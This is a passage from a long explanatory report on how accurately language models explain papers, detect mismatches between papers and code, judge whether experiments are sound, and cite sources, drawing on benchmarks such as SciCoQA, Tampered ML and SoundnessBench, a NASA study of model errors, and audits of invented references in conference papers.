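A model can read a paper correctly and still describe the wrong method if the code that produced the results does something else. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether models can find such discrepancies. Its benchmark contains 92 real discrepancies and 543 synthetic ones.

A mismatch between a paper and its code counts if the code does something different from the description, leaves out a step that the paper describes, or does something important that the paper leaves out. Ordinary bugs don't count, and neither do default settings that a user can change to match the paper. GRPO's KL penalty probably wouldn't count either, because the published pseudocode and the code both use K3 as a loss. The mistake is in the explanation of the formula, so a model could compare the pseudocode and the code line by line and find nothing wrong.

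The real cases came from GitHub issues and reproducibility reports. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 10,636 issues (user reports of problems) from 1,890 repositories linked to papers. A small language model picked out 232 that seemed to report a discrepancy, and a manual check left 59. They also took 171 reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce a published paper. GPT-5 extracted 132 possible discrepancies from these, and a manual check left 65. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared all 124 remaining cases with the papers and code, and a person settled the cases on which the models disagreed, which left 92. If both models wrongly rejected some of the subtler discrepancies, the benchmark is easier than it should be.

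For the synthetic cases, GPT-5 changed the code of 204 other papers so that it no longer matched the text, typically by adding or removing only a few lines.

#### A sigmoid that the paper leaves out

One of the real cases involves FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation), a technique that lets an extra input adjust the values inside a neural network. In this paper, the extra input is a list of weights for the different parts of the loss. Two small networks convert the list into a scale σ and a shift μ, and the layer changes each internal value f to:

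σ × f + μ

The code also includes a step that is missing from the paper. Before using σ and μ, it passes both through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose f is 2 and the two small networks output 3 and −1. The paper's formula gives 3 × 2 − 1 = 5. In the code, the sigmoid turns 3 into about 0.95 and −1 into about 0.27, so the result is about 2.17, and it could not exceed 3 whatever the small networks output. The paper's layer can amplify a value, reverse its sign or shift it downwards, whereas in the code the scale can only shrink a value and the shift can only raise it.

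A model that explained this method from the PDF would describe the paper accurately but get the experiments wrong. A researcher who relied on that explanation might, for example, blame the training data for the extra input having so little effect.

In another real case, closer to alignment research, the paper defines a model's confidence on a question as the share of its sampled answers that are correct. The code takes the maximum over the answers instead of the average, so a model that gets one answer in ten right has a confidence of 1, not 0.1. The code then uses these numbers to build training data. In a third case, the code's loss has the wrong sign. The paper penalises negative values of a certain quantity, but the code sets negative values to zero and penalises positive ones.

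Of the real cases, 25% are discrepancies in the algorithm (the order of steps or the core logic) and 24% are discrepancies in the loss. So about half concern the parts of a method that people are most likely to ask a model to explain.

#### How many discrepancies models find

Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave each paper and its code to 22 models and prompted them to list discrepancies between the two. They used another model, GPT-OSS 20B, to check whether any item on the list matched the known discrepancy. The results agreed well, though not perfectly, with a sample the researchers marked by hand.

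The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). GPT-5 found 41.3%. It found 70.0% of the synthetic discrepancies, but it had written those itself.

| Model | All real cases | Step missing from the code | Paper and code differ | Detail missing from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 62.7% | 56.4% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | 70.1% | 63.8% | 45.2% |
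| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 70.1% | 68.0% | 51.6% |

(The last three columns combine real and synthetic cases.)

All three models were worst at finding details in the code that the paper omits, such as the sigmoid. This makes sense because a model can look in the code for each step that the paper describes. To find an important omission, it has to recognise the one detail that matters among hundreds that nobody would expect a paper to include.

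Long repositories also made discrepancies harder to find. GPT-5 found 77.5% of them when the relevant code was within the first 32,000 tokens of the prompt, but 50.7% when it came after 131,000. Models may also have found some discrepancies without relying much on the paper. When the researchers removed it from the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro still found 25% of the real discrepancies, perhaps by using descriptions in the repository or remembering the paper from its training.

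The discrepancies that models report are usually real. For 20 of the papers, the researchers checked by hand every reported discrepancy that didn't match a known one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 48 of 51 cases (94.1%), GPT-5 in 60 of 70 (85.7%) and GPT-OSS 20B in 69 of 103 (67.0%). Most of GPT-OSS's errors came from misreading the code, while some of GPT-5's came from false assumptions about what a library function does. One of Gemini's three errors was a formula memorized from a different paper.

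The check also showed how incomplete the original list was. With the newly confirmed cases, the 20 papers had 129 discrepancies, an average of more than six each. Most papers probably have fewer, since these were in the benchmark because someone had already found a problem. The three models had helped to write this longer list, but each found only 41% to 56% of the discrepancies on it.

### What several agents gain over one

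Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, found a way to catch many more of the real SciCoQA discrepancies (this is a different team from the one behind *The Last Human-Written Paper*). Their system, which they presented in September, divides the work among several agents and searches in both directions:

- From paper to code: one agent lists the claims in the paper that someone could check, and another looks for each of them in the code.
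- From code to paper: one agent lists the notable things that the code does, and another looks for them in the paper.

Searches in both directions produce false alarms. Papers are vague, so an agent may guess what a sentence means and then report that the code doesn't match the guess. To prevent this, Dude has a second pair of agents reread the paper, make the description more precise and compare it with the code again, for up to two rounds. When searching from code to paper, agents may report trivia, so Dude filters out details that have little to do with the paper's contribution. For instance, code that compresses a model's numbers to 8 bits matters in a paper about compression but probably not in one about a new kind of attention layer.

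These are the results with GPT-5.4. Recall is the share of known discrepancies that the system found, and precision is roughly the share of its reports that were right.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| One agent, told to search in both directions | 64.1% | 84.3% |
| Several agents, without Dude's extra checks | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% |

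With DeepSeek V4, Dude raised recall from 52.2% to 75.0% and precision from 84.2% to 93.2%. Telling one agent to look in both directions helped much less than giving each direction to a separate agent. The largest gain was on details missing from the paper, where recall rose by an average of 28.5 points across four models. Dude used only 7% more tokens than a single agent when both ran on GPT-5.4.

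Dude's figures aren't directly comparable with those of Baumgärtner and Gurevych, because Liu, Zhao and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and calculated precision differently. They left out correct reports that weren't on the benchmark's list, while Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked exactly those reports by hand. Dude's agents also sort claims into the same six categories as SciCoQA (algorithm, model, loss, evaluation, data and training), so the design may suit this benchmark especially well. But Dude also did well on 20 newer papers from outside the benchmark, making 45 valid reports and 3 invalid ones, while a single agent made 29 valid and 3 invalid.

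For a researcher, the difference matters most when the checker finds nothing. Suppose half of all repositories contain one important discrepancy and the checker never raises a false alarm. If it finds 46.7% of discrepancies, a clean report lowers the chance of a discrepancy from 50% to about 35%. With Dude's 80.4%, the chance falls to about 16%, which is still no guarantee. The same comparison is needed when AI agents write both the code and the description, as in Anthropic's 2026 project on automated alignment research.

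### Why these rates cannot be averaged

The average of 67.8%, 39.95% and 46.7%, about 51%, is not a useful measure of how often models misread research because it doesn't describe any task that a researcher would give a model.

GPT-5 illustrates the problem because three of these studies tested it, and their differing results can all be accurate. It got 61% of the ELAIPBench questions wrong. In SciCoQA, it missed 59% of the real discrepancies but only 30% of the synthetic ones, and when it reported a discrepancy that wasn't on the list, it was wrong 14% of the time. It made about ten major errors in each paper it rewrote.

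Much of the difference comes from how the researchers selected the questions. ELAIPBench kept only questions that weaker models couldn't answer, and the real cases in SciCoQA are discrepancies that somebody had noticed and reported. An everyday error rate would require a random sample of the questions that alignment researchers ask, and nobody took one. Another limitation is that none of these studies covers the models that Artificial Analysis tested in late 2026.

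Access to sources can affect accuracy as much as the choice of model. Miyai and colleagues repeated their experiment on 12 papers with summaries of about 1,500 words instead of 460. On the same 12 papers, Sonnet 4.6's major contradictions fell from 9.8 per paper to 2.3, as the longer summaries left less for the model to guess. Someone who pastes in only the abstract should therefore expect many more errors in the explanation than someone who supplies the full text and the code.

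The studies also mark mistakes differently. Suppose an explanation of a training method makes ten claims, and the only wrong one describes the loss. That claim is the only one that matters to a researcher about to run an experiment on the loss. ELAIPBench would give the explanation zero, as it does for any mistake. *The Last Human-Written Paper* might give it half a mark for conveying the main point, or nothing because of the factual error. Paper Reconstruction Evaluation would add one major contradiction to the paper's total, regardless of the nine correct claims. SciCoQA would score only whether the model had spotted the discrepancy on the list, not the explanation's overall accuracy.

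## Whether models can tell sound experiments from flawed ones

Researchers also ask language models whether an experiment supports its authors' conclusions. A model can describe every detail of a paper correctly and still get this wrong, for instance by calling a comparison fair when one method had more training data than the other.

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested whether models can tell sound experiments from flawed ones, using 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals. Each pair contains an experiment from a published machine learning paper and a copy with one added flaw, and the model has to pick the sounder design. Anthropic's models did best, and several of the researchers work at Anthropic.

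### How a published experiment becomes a test item

The experiments come from 981 papers that three leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) singled out as orals or spotlights between 2024 and 2026. Language models did most of the construction:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 listed the facts of one experiment, such as its data, procedure, metrics and controls. It marked anything that the paper left out as unspecified.
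2. A model rewrote the list as a proposal, as if nobody had run the experiment yet. The median proposal is about 1,050 words long.
3. Opus 4.6 planned a flaw and then edited the proposal to include it. The median edit changes 2.0% of the text, or roughly 20 words.
4. Other model calls checked that the original matched the paper, that the edit would change the experiment, that a reader could detect the flaw without the paper, and that nothing in the wording gave the altered version away.

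The team tried once to repair each proposal that failed a check, and discarded any that failed again. They also removed pairs that a group of models judged correctly, which makes the test harder than the full set would be. The original in each pair only has to be better than the altered copy.

### One flaw from start to finish

Human reviewers later checked some of the pairs. They practised on an example in which the altered design tunes its hyperparameters on the test set. Researchers normally tune on separate validation data and use the test set only for the final measurement.

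Some made-up numbers show why this matters. Suppose a new method and an older one both have a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 1,000 questions. Chance alone then moves a measured score by about 1.3 percentage points (one standard deviation). The researchers try 20 learning rates for the new method, all equally good, and report the one with the highest test score. If the chance variation were independent across the 20 runs, the best score would be about 82.4% on average. The older method, which they didn't tune this way, scores about 80%, so the new method appears to be 2.4 points better when there is no difference. (The real effect would be smaller, because all 20 runs answer the same questions.)

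To judge this pair correctly, a model has to identify where the tuning happens, recognise that the reported score is the best of many and partly due to luck, and conclude that the comparison doesn't support the claim. The practice example also includes a harmless phrase about following established best practices as a distractor.

Leaks of this kind make up 2.8% of the benchmark. The most common flaw, at 20.5%, is a confounded comparison, in which something else changes along with the thing being tested.

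### Results, and the effect of order

Each model judges every pair twice, once with the original first and once with it second. A model that always picks the first design would be right half the time if each pair were shown once, but it would never be right in both orders. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in each order and 25% of the time in both.

Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9% of pairs. The older Opus 4.6 averaged about 66% accuracy across the two orders but was right in both on only 43% of pairs. Its answer depended on the order for another 47%, where it was right in exactly one, and it was wrong in both orders on the remaining 10%.

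When a model was right only once, the original had usually come first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation for this, but suggest that reading the flawed design first may distort a model's assessment of the original.

The models don't seem to be guessing when they are right in only one order. The team had Opus 4.7 check whether the reasoning behind the right answer in these cases identified the planted flaw. For Opus 4.6, which had also written the flaws, the reasoning did so in 801 of 871 cases (92.0%). So the model could usually explain what was wrong with the altered design, yet it preferred that design when the order changed.

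Swapping the order of the designs is therefore a useful check. When Opus 4.6 chose the same design in both orders, it was right about 81% of the time (43 of 53 cases), compared with 66% for a single answer. For Opus 5, the published figures imply well over 90%.

Claude Fable 5 is harder to score because it declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs, 125 of them in both orders and 19 in one. Its result depends on how one counts these:

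| Treatment of declined pairs | Fable 5, right in both orders |
|---|---|
| Use Opus 5's answers instead | About 79% |
| Leave them out | 79.6% |
| Count them as errors | 73.5% |

The headline result uses Opus 5's answers, which is reasonable for a researcher who can ask a second model, but it measures the two models combined. Leaving the pairs out is fair only if they were of average difficulty. It isn't clear from these numbers that Fable 5 is the better judge.

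### How models justify the wrong choice

Ebadian and colleagues read the models' reasoning in cases where they picked the flawed design. They describe several recurring mistakes, though they don't count how often each occurs:

- Misremembering the source: one model "recalled" the original paper, quoted it incorrectly and chose the altered design because it matched the false quotation.
- Taking detail for rigour: a model noticed that a design leaked some information it shouldn't have, but preferred it because the proposal disclosed the leak openly, while the other design left the procedure unspecified.
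- Taking common practice for validity: a model favoured a design partly because it followed the usual practice in reinforcement learning from images.
- Contradicting itself: with the original first, a model called it a red flag that the altered design left certain failures out of a win rate. With the original second, it praised the same exclusion for isolating the effect under study.

Models also repeated the flawed proposal's own reasons. For example, suppose researchers add harmful examples to a model's prompt and measure how quickly it becomes more willing to help with harmful requests. They want to know whether safety training slows this rate, so they should estimate it separately before and after the training. A flawed proposal might instead fit a single rate to all the data "to reduce noise". If the rates were 0.5 and 0.3, this analysis might report 0.4 for both, because it assumes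 that nothing changed. Reducing noise is usually a good aim, so a model judging the proposal might accept this reason even though a single rate can't show whether the training had an effect.

In many of these cases the model had found the relevant problem but gave it too little weight. On a harder set of 896 pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when told that one design contained a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. Opus 4.7 also improved when given separate critiques of both designs, without being told that either had an added flaw. A researcher rarely knows that a design contains exactly one flaw, or which type it is, but could ask about each type in turn.

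### Whether stated confidence warns the reader

Models were prompted to rate their confidence as high, medium or low. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported high confidence on every item, so its ratings gave readers no warning of errors. Taken literally, "every item" includes the 258 pairs on which its choice changed with the order of the pair, where one of its two answers had to be wrong.

Other models' ratings varied more. On pairs they judged correctly both times, several models were less confident when the original came second, the order in which models made more mistakes. The effect was strongest in the Opus models and also appeared in GPT-5.5. These ratings may therefore carry some information, but Ebadian and colleagues don't report accuracy at each confidence level, so readers can't tell how often a "high" answer from these models is wrong.

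The models also produced longer reasoning when the original came second. This doesn't fully explain the lower confidence, since for most of these models the reasoning was longer even on pairs where confidence stayed the same.

### How much the scores can show

Some of the benchmark's official answers are doubtful. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, with only one reviewer per pair. They chose a design from each pair, then learned which one had the added flaw and judged whether the flaw was real and important. Ebadian and colleagues estimate from these judgments that 86% of the benchmark's pairs are valid, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%.

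Doubtful pairs are more common among those that models get wrong. Reviewers judged 66% of the pairs valid when none of three strong models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7) had been right in both orders, compared with 93% when at least two had. For most of the rejected pairs, reviewers agreed that the edit changed the experiment but didn't think the change made the experiment clearly worse.

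The estimate implies that roughly 260 pairs in the benchmark are ambiguous or invalid, so even a perfect judge might not score 100%. Opus 5 failed on about 410 pairs. Some of those failures may be defensible choices, but nobody checked how many.

The reviewers preferred the original in only 59% of cases before they saw the answer. This suggests that many of the flaws are subtle, but it isn't a fair measure of human ability, because the sample contained many difficult pairs and the first choice was mainly meant to make reviewers engage with the designs.

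Removing the easy pairs from the test lowers the scores, but showing the model a clean version of a design next to the flawed one raises them, because the model can see exactly where the two differ. In practice, a researcher usually has only one design to check.

Ebadian and colleagues also had models score each proposal alone from 0 to 100, three times. A model got a pair right if the original had the higher average score. Every model did 4 to 19 points worse than in the direct comparison. Opus 5 was the best at 68.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The comparable figure for judging pairs is its per-order accuracy of more than 85%, not the 77.9%.

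The benchmark also tests judgement rather than explanation. A model that recognises a flaw in someone else's design might still introduce the same flaw into its own, or fail to mention it when summarising the paper. The study didn't cover Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5.

### When a model has to approve or reject one proposal

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR instead of artificial flaws. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results, and the conference reviewers' soundness scores served as labels. Papers averaging 3 or more counted as high soundness and those averaging 2 or less as low. The benchmark excludes papers with scores in between, which should make the two groups easier to tell apart.

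With a standard prompt, twelve models approved 74.0% of the low-soundness proposals on average. A stricter prompt, which told them to reject a proposal unless the evidence for it was clear, cut this to 19.9% but also made them reject most of the good ones. The last two columns below show what a verdict would be worth if half of all proposals were sound:

| Prompt | Low-soundness proposals approved | High-soundness proposals approved | Chance that an approved proposal is sound | Chance that a rejected proposal is unsound |
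|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 91.8% | 55% | 76% |
| Strict | 19.9% | 36.2% | 65% | 56% |

Under the standard prompt, a model's approval barely changes the odds that a proposal is strong, on average, while rejection is a fairly useful warning. But models varied widely, and the strict prompt helped some and hurt others. GPT-5.4 was the most balanced model under the standard prompt, approving 35% of the weak proposals and 75% of the strong ones, but under the strict prompt it rejected every proposal, which made its verdicts useless. Opus 4.6 did better with the strict prompt, rejecting 72% of the weak proposals and approving 66% of the strong ones.

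The conference reviewers had read complete papers, so they may have marked some down for problems that only appeared in the results. Twelve machine learning researchers therefore judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. Models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound. The prompt may partly explain this. It defined the two categories partly by the strength of the scientific contribution, so a model could approve a flawed test because the idea was interesting.

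As in Tampered ML, models sometimes found a problem and then discounted it. One low-soundness proposal concerned MUTUD, a method that trains on both sound and video but needs only one of them once trained. This was claimed to save computation, but the plan did not include measuring how much computation the method used. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission but still approved the proposal. Opus 4.6 also approved it, suggesting that the plan might cover these measurements implicitly.

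Models are better at catching blatant errors. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 high-soundness proposals with ones from unrelated fields, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

### Using a reviewer model to check an explanation

Researchers could use a second language model as a reviewer to check an explanation before they rely on it. Neither study tested this directly. Checking an explanation against a paper is partly a matter of reading, and may be easier than judging whether an experiment is sound. But if the explanation says why a method works, the reviewer needs much the same judgement that these studies tested.

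The usual account of GRPO's KL penalty would be hard for a model to judge because it is specific, describes common practice, and appeals to a real statistical principle, unbiasedness. Ebadian and colleagues saw models treat each of these features as a sign of soundness, even when a principle was true but didn't apply. A reviewer model could easily approve the account without working out the gradient of the penalty.

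A model's specific objection deserves more weight than its approval, because an objection gives the researcher something to check and an approval does not. In SciCoQA, most of the discrepancies that models reported were real. Approval from a second model may add little, since there were 290 Tampered ML pairs that none of the three strong models judged correctly in both orders.

If two explanations conflict, the researcher can show them to the reviewer in both orders and disregard the verdict if it changes. If there is only one explanation, the researcher could ask the reviewer to write a rival explanation and compare the two, but the comparison won't reveal a mistake that both contain.

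## Errors that scientists and peer reviewers missed

A wrong explanation does little harm if the reader notices that it is wrong. Tests of models can't measure how often readers notice, but two sets of findings from 2026 give some idea. In one study, scientists judged a model's answers about papers they had written. Several other teams searched published machine learning papers for references to works that don't exist, which the authors and peer reviewers had missed.

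### Scientists judging answers about their own papers

The study of scientists, *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), comes from the University of Minnesota and NASA's Langley Research Center. The researchers built a question-answering system around Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model that can run on a laboratory's own computers. For each question, the system selected about 60 relevant sentences from the papers and gave them to the model. The researchers instructed the model to use only these sentences, to cite the paper and section for each claim, and to say when the sentences didn't contain the answer.

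Three NASA scientists with 15 to 40 years of research experience took part in the first phase. Two of them wrote 68 questions about nine of their own papers and commented on the answers. The research team, which included all three scientists and a language model developer, sorted the comments into 20 error patterns in seven categories. The categories were incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine several papers, formatting problems and technical failures.

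In the second phase, ten more scientists from NASA Langley each chose three papers they had written and asked 12 questions about them. In a two-hour session, they first read the answers while thinking aloud and pointed out any faults, without having seen the list of error types. They then judged the answers using more than 30 questions based on the list, such as whether the acronyms were right and whether the tables mentioned in the answer existed.

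The scientists were well placed to catch mistakes because they knew the papers, could open them to check, and had the task of finding faults. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking for oneself, should therefore have been weaker than in ordinary use.

### The "BVI noise" answer

One first-phase question was about blade-vortex interaction (BVI) noise, which helicopter rotors make when a blade runs into the swirling air that another blade has left behind. The scientist asked whether a shortcut called the compact assumption would make the calculated high-frequency noise less accurate. The shortcut treats sound from all parts of a blade as if it reached the listener at the same moment.

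The model's answer went wrong in the first sentence and then built on the mistake:

1. It expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem", which doesn't even fit the letters.
2. It explained that the compact assumption applies to the monopole term, the part of the sound that comes from the blade pushing air aside.
3. It warned that the shortcut can cause errors at high frequencies, and described a way to reduce them by dividing the blade's volume among several lines.
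4. It concluded that the shortcut can affect high-frequency noise in "BVI computation", but that the effect on accuracy was unclear from the paper.

The scientist pointed out that BVI noise belongs to the dipole term, which comes from the forces on the blade. So the model had discussed errors in the wrong term. The scientist didn't dispute what the answer said about the shortcut. The usual account of GRPO's KL penalty has a similar flaw, since it uses true statements about an estimator's value to answer a question about its gradient.

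Martin-Boyle and colleagues point out that an answer like this is internally consistent and might seem credible to a non-expert. A newcomer could have caught the wrong acronym by searching the paper for "BVI". But they would also have needed to know which term this kind of noise belongs to in order to see that the mistake made the rest of the answer irrelevant.

A scientist in the second phase caught a similar error about a mechanism. The model was asked what a diffractive optic is, and it answered that the optic changes light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffraction. All four are real optical processes, but a diffractive optic works by diffraction.

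### What the scientists noticed with and without the list

The table shows how many of the ten scientists in the second phase reported each kind of error. The last column seems to include only scientists who hadn't already reported that kind of error unaided.

| Kind of error | Reported unaided | Reported only with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right in outline, wrong in detail | 8 | 2 |
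| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstood the question | 8 | 1 |
| Made-up technical content | 3 | Not on the list |
| Answered a different question | 1 | 2 |
| Ignored a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Made-up page, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Made-up citation details | 1 | 8 |

The list made by far the biggest difference for citations. The model often attached false details to real papers, such as the wrong journal or the wrong co-authors. Only one scientist set out to check the citations before seeing the list. Others came across mistakes by chance, as when one noticed errors in their own name. (For citations, the text of the study names five scientists who found errors with the list, while its table says eight. Even five would be the largest gain for any specific kind of error.)

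The scientists knew enough to find these errors, since they were reading about their own papers. The list added an instruction to look for them. One of its questions is whether the authors, year, title and other details of each citation are correct, which a reader can check just by comparing the citation with the real paper.

There is less evidence that the list helps scientists find wrong explanations of how something works. All ten scientists had already reported at least one misinterpretation, so the list couldn't raise that number. Made-up technical content, the category that includes the diffractive optic, wasn't on the list because the team only identified it as a separate type during the second phase. The list included a question about technical terms and acronyms, but nobody reported a new error of that kind. Either there were none left to find or the question didn't help.

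The scientists also found fault with answers that were roughly true. One asked how diffractive optics are made and got an answer about their properties and uses. "Most everything here is true, but none of it is how they're made," the scientist said. In the first phase, the model correctly named four measurements that the researchers had made on their microphones, but left out the calibration settings and test conditions. The scientists considered the answer misleading because the results depend on those details.

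Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted scientists rather than errors, so these numbers are not detection rates. Someone who caught one misinterpretation and overlooked four was counted the same as someone who caught all five. Nobody identified every error in the answers, so it is unknown how many went unnoticed even with the list. The scientists always read the answers without the list first, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. No group read the answers twice without the list.

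The study was small and qualitative, and its main purpose was to identify kinds of errors. The scientists worked in fields such as aeroacoustics and materials science, not machine learning. Mixtral is also much weaker than the models researchers use in late 2026, so its errors were probably more frequent and more obvious.

An alignment researcher who asks a model about an unfamiliar method is in a worse position to notice errors than these scientists, because the researcher doesn't already know the answer. One of the scientists made the same point about omissions, worrying that people who hadn't read a paper closely wouldn't know that the model had ignored an important section.

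### Invented references in accepted papers

The scientists rarely checked citations, yet citation errors are the easiest kind to count on a large scale. Judging whether an explanation is right can take an expert hours, while checking whether a cited paper exists usually takes only a quick search.

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, July 2026) is the most useful audit for estimating how often such errors occur. Its program, RefChecker, looks up each reference in several bibliographic databases and searches the web for any it can't find. The audit covered the final versions of papers accepted at three machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and one security conference (USENIX Security).

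They count a reference as hallucinated only if the cited work doesn't exist or its author list is substantially wrong. They don't count a wrong year or venue, a slightly different spelling of a name, or a citation to a preprint that has since appeared in a journal.

By this definition, usually less than 1% of references are hallucinated. But in 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two references that were probably hallucinated. A few papers had five or more, and even some award-winning papers had hallucinated references. The share of papers is higher than the share of references because each paper cites many works. If 20 papers have 50 references each, and one paper has two hallucinated references, then 5% of the papers are affected but only 0.2% of the references.

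The company GPTZero had drawn attention to the problem in January. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, scanned 4,841 of the conference's 5,290 accepted papers (the total is from The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*). They listed 100 invented citations, 15 of them in one paper. They give the number of affected papers as 51 in their text but 53 in the heading of their table, and Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports at least 53.

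GPTZero sells software that detects such citations, and according to Goldman, ICLR has hired the company to check future submissions. The company benefits when people take the problem seriously, which is a reason for caution about its claim that the tool is more than 99% accurate. This financial interest matters less for the 100 examples, because the company printed them in full and anyone can look them up.

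The NeurIPS board replied that working out the implications would take much more effort. It said that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, the content of those papers was "not necessarily invalidated". For example, an author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference.

### Why the audits disagree

Other teams have counted false references, with different results. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, checked 2.2 million citations from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nature (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three computer science conferences.

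| Audit | Papers from 2025 | What a paper needed to be counted | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS | Two or more references that probably don't exist or have substantially wrong authors | About 5% |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS | One or more invented citations, confirmed by hand | 1.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight conferences | One or more untraceable or incorrect citations, confirmed by hand | 1.6% |
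| Analysis described by Nature | Three conferences | One or more potentially hallucinated citations | 2.6% |

RefChecker gives the highest figure even though it required two false references per paper and the others required one. One likely reason is that GPTZero published only confirmed cases. It wrote that it had found hundreds of hallucinated citations, so its 1.1% is best read as a minimum. The program that Xu and colleagues used compares only titles, so it accepts a reference with a real title and invented authors. RefChecker's count may also include some false alarms.

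False alarms are a serious problem for automated audits. Xu and colleagues' program flagged 2,530 citations, and 16 people spent about a month checking them. Only 739 (29%) were invalid. Most of the others were real works that the program had failed to find, and the rest were websites and other non-academic sources.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) gives a more extreme example. In January, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any publication. A reader's question prompted a re-examination, and the corrected version from November puts the share of fabricated references at 0.14% (13 of 9,012). The original program often garbled citations when extracting them from PDF files. For instance, it included text that came after an identifier and then couldn't find the result in any database. None of the 939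 citations it had flagged as phantoms matched a fabricated reference.

Programs can also miss fabricated references. In İlter's corrected audit, nine of the 13 fabricated references mixed real papers' details with invented ones, and an automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of these nine. Two references included the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so looking up the identifier seemed to confirm them.

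In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested RefChecker and four other tools. They concluded that the tools give useful early warnings but are limited by badly extracted references, gaps in databases and inconsistent results. The estimate of one in twenty could therefore be too high or too low.

### How the rate has changed

False references have become more common, according to the audits. Russinovich and colleagues found increases at several of the conferences they audited after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In the analysis that Nature describes, the share of affected papers rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025. Xu and colleagues found that the share stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% every year from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025.

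The early years in Xu and colleagues' data show that people produced false references long before they could use chatbots. The most common false reference in the data is a wrong title for the paper on AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust. It appeared in 16 papers and probably came from a website's citation button. Mistakes in references can thus spread by copying, as the mistake about GRPO's KL penalty did. Language models are the most obvious explanation for the sudden rise in false references, but it would be wrong to blame them for every one in 2025.

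### Whether anyone had looked

GPTZero says that three or more reviewers read each paper and missed the false citations it found. A reviewer can miss a false citation either by checking it and being fooled or by never reading it. Some of the examples suggest that nobody read them, because a specialist could have spotted the errors without looking anything up. One lists its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another as "John Doe and Jane Smith". A third attributes DeepFM, a recommendation method, to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, who are famous in machine learning for their paper on the Adam optimiser.

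A survey by Xu and colleagues supports this interpretation. Of 30 people who had reviewed papers, 23 said they don't check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Authors are not much more careful, since 39 of the 94 respondents said they paste in formatted references without checking them. Of the 75 who use AI tools for research, 13 said they cite papers that a tool suggested without reading them. The samples are small, and people may understate their own carelessness.

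NeurIPS says it told its 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations, but that general instruction evidently wasn't enough. The NASA scientists did much better with their list, but they had specific questions and time set aside to answer them. A NeurIPS reviewer has to assess a whole paper, and the conference's main track received 21,575 submissions that year.

Careful checking can also miss fabricated references. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, told the Chinese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, about using a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. Topaz knew that chatbots hallucinate and checked every reference, but the journal's editor questioned one that turned out to be invented. This led Topaz to audit about 2.5 million biomedical papers. By then, 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references had been neither corrected nor retracted, so few of these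 errors seem to come to light after publication.

### Whether a false reference casts doubt on the method

The NeurIPS board is right that a paper can have a false reference and a sound method. The damage depends on what the reference was for. The "John Doe and Jane Smith" entry has the title of a real paper, so a reader can still find the work. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post that criticises the board's reply, suggests counting a reference as hallucinated if an average reader can't work out in a reasonable time which paper it refers to.

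When a cited paper does not exist, any claim that rests on it loses its support. Suppose a paper on reward hacking says that earlier work found weak KL penalties to be ineffective, and the only reference for this is invented. A reader should disregard that claim, but the paper's own experiments could still be sound. But if the authors chose not to test weak penalties because of the supposed finding, the false reference has affected the study's design.

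Reviewers who miss an invented reference may still catch errors in the method, because their time is limited and they may spend it on the method, which matters more. But errors in a method are much harder to find. RefChecker can check a paper's references for about four cents, while finding the mistake in GRPO's penalty takes a derivation or a calculation. That mistake spread through papers and software, which is better evidence that specialists overlook errors in methods than false references are.

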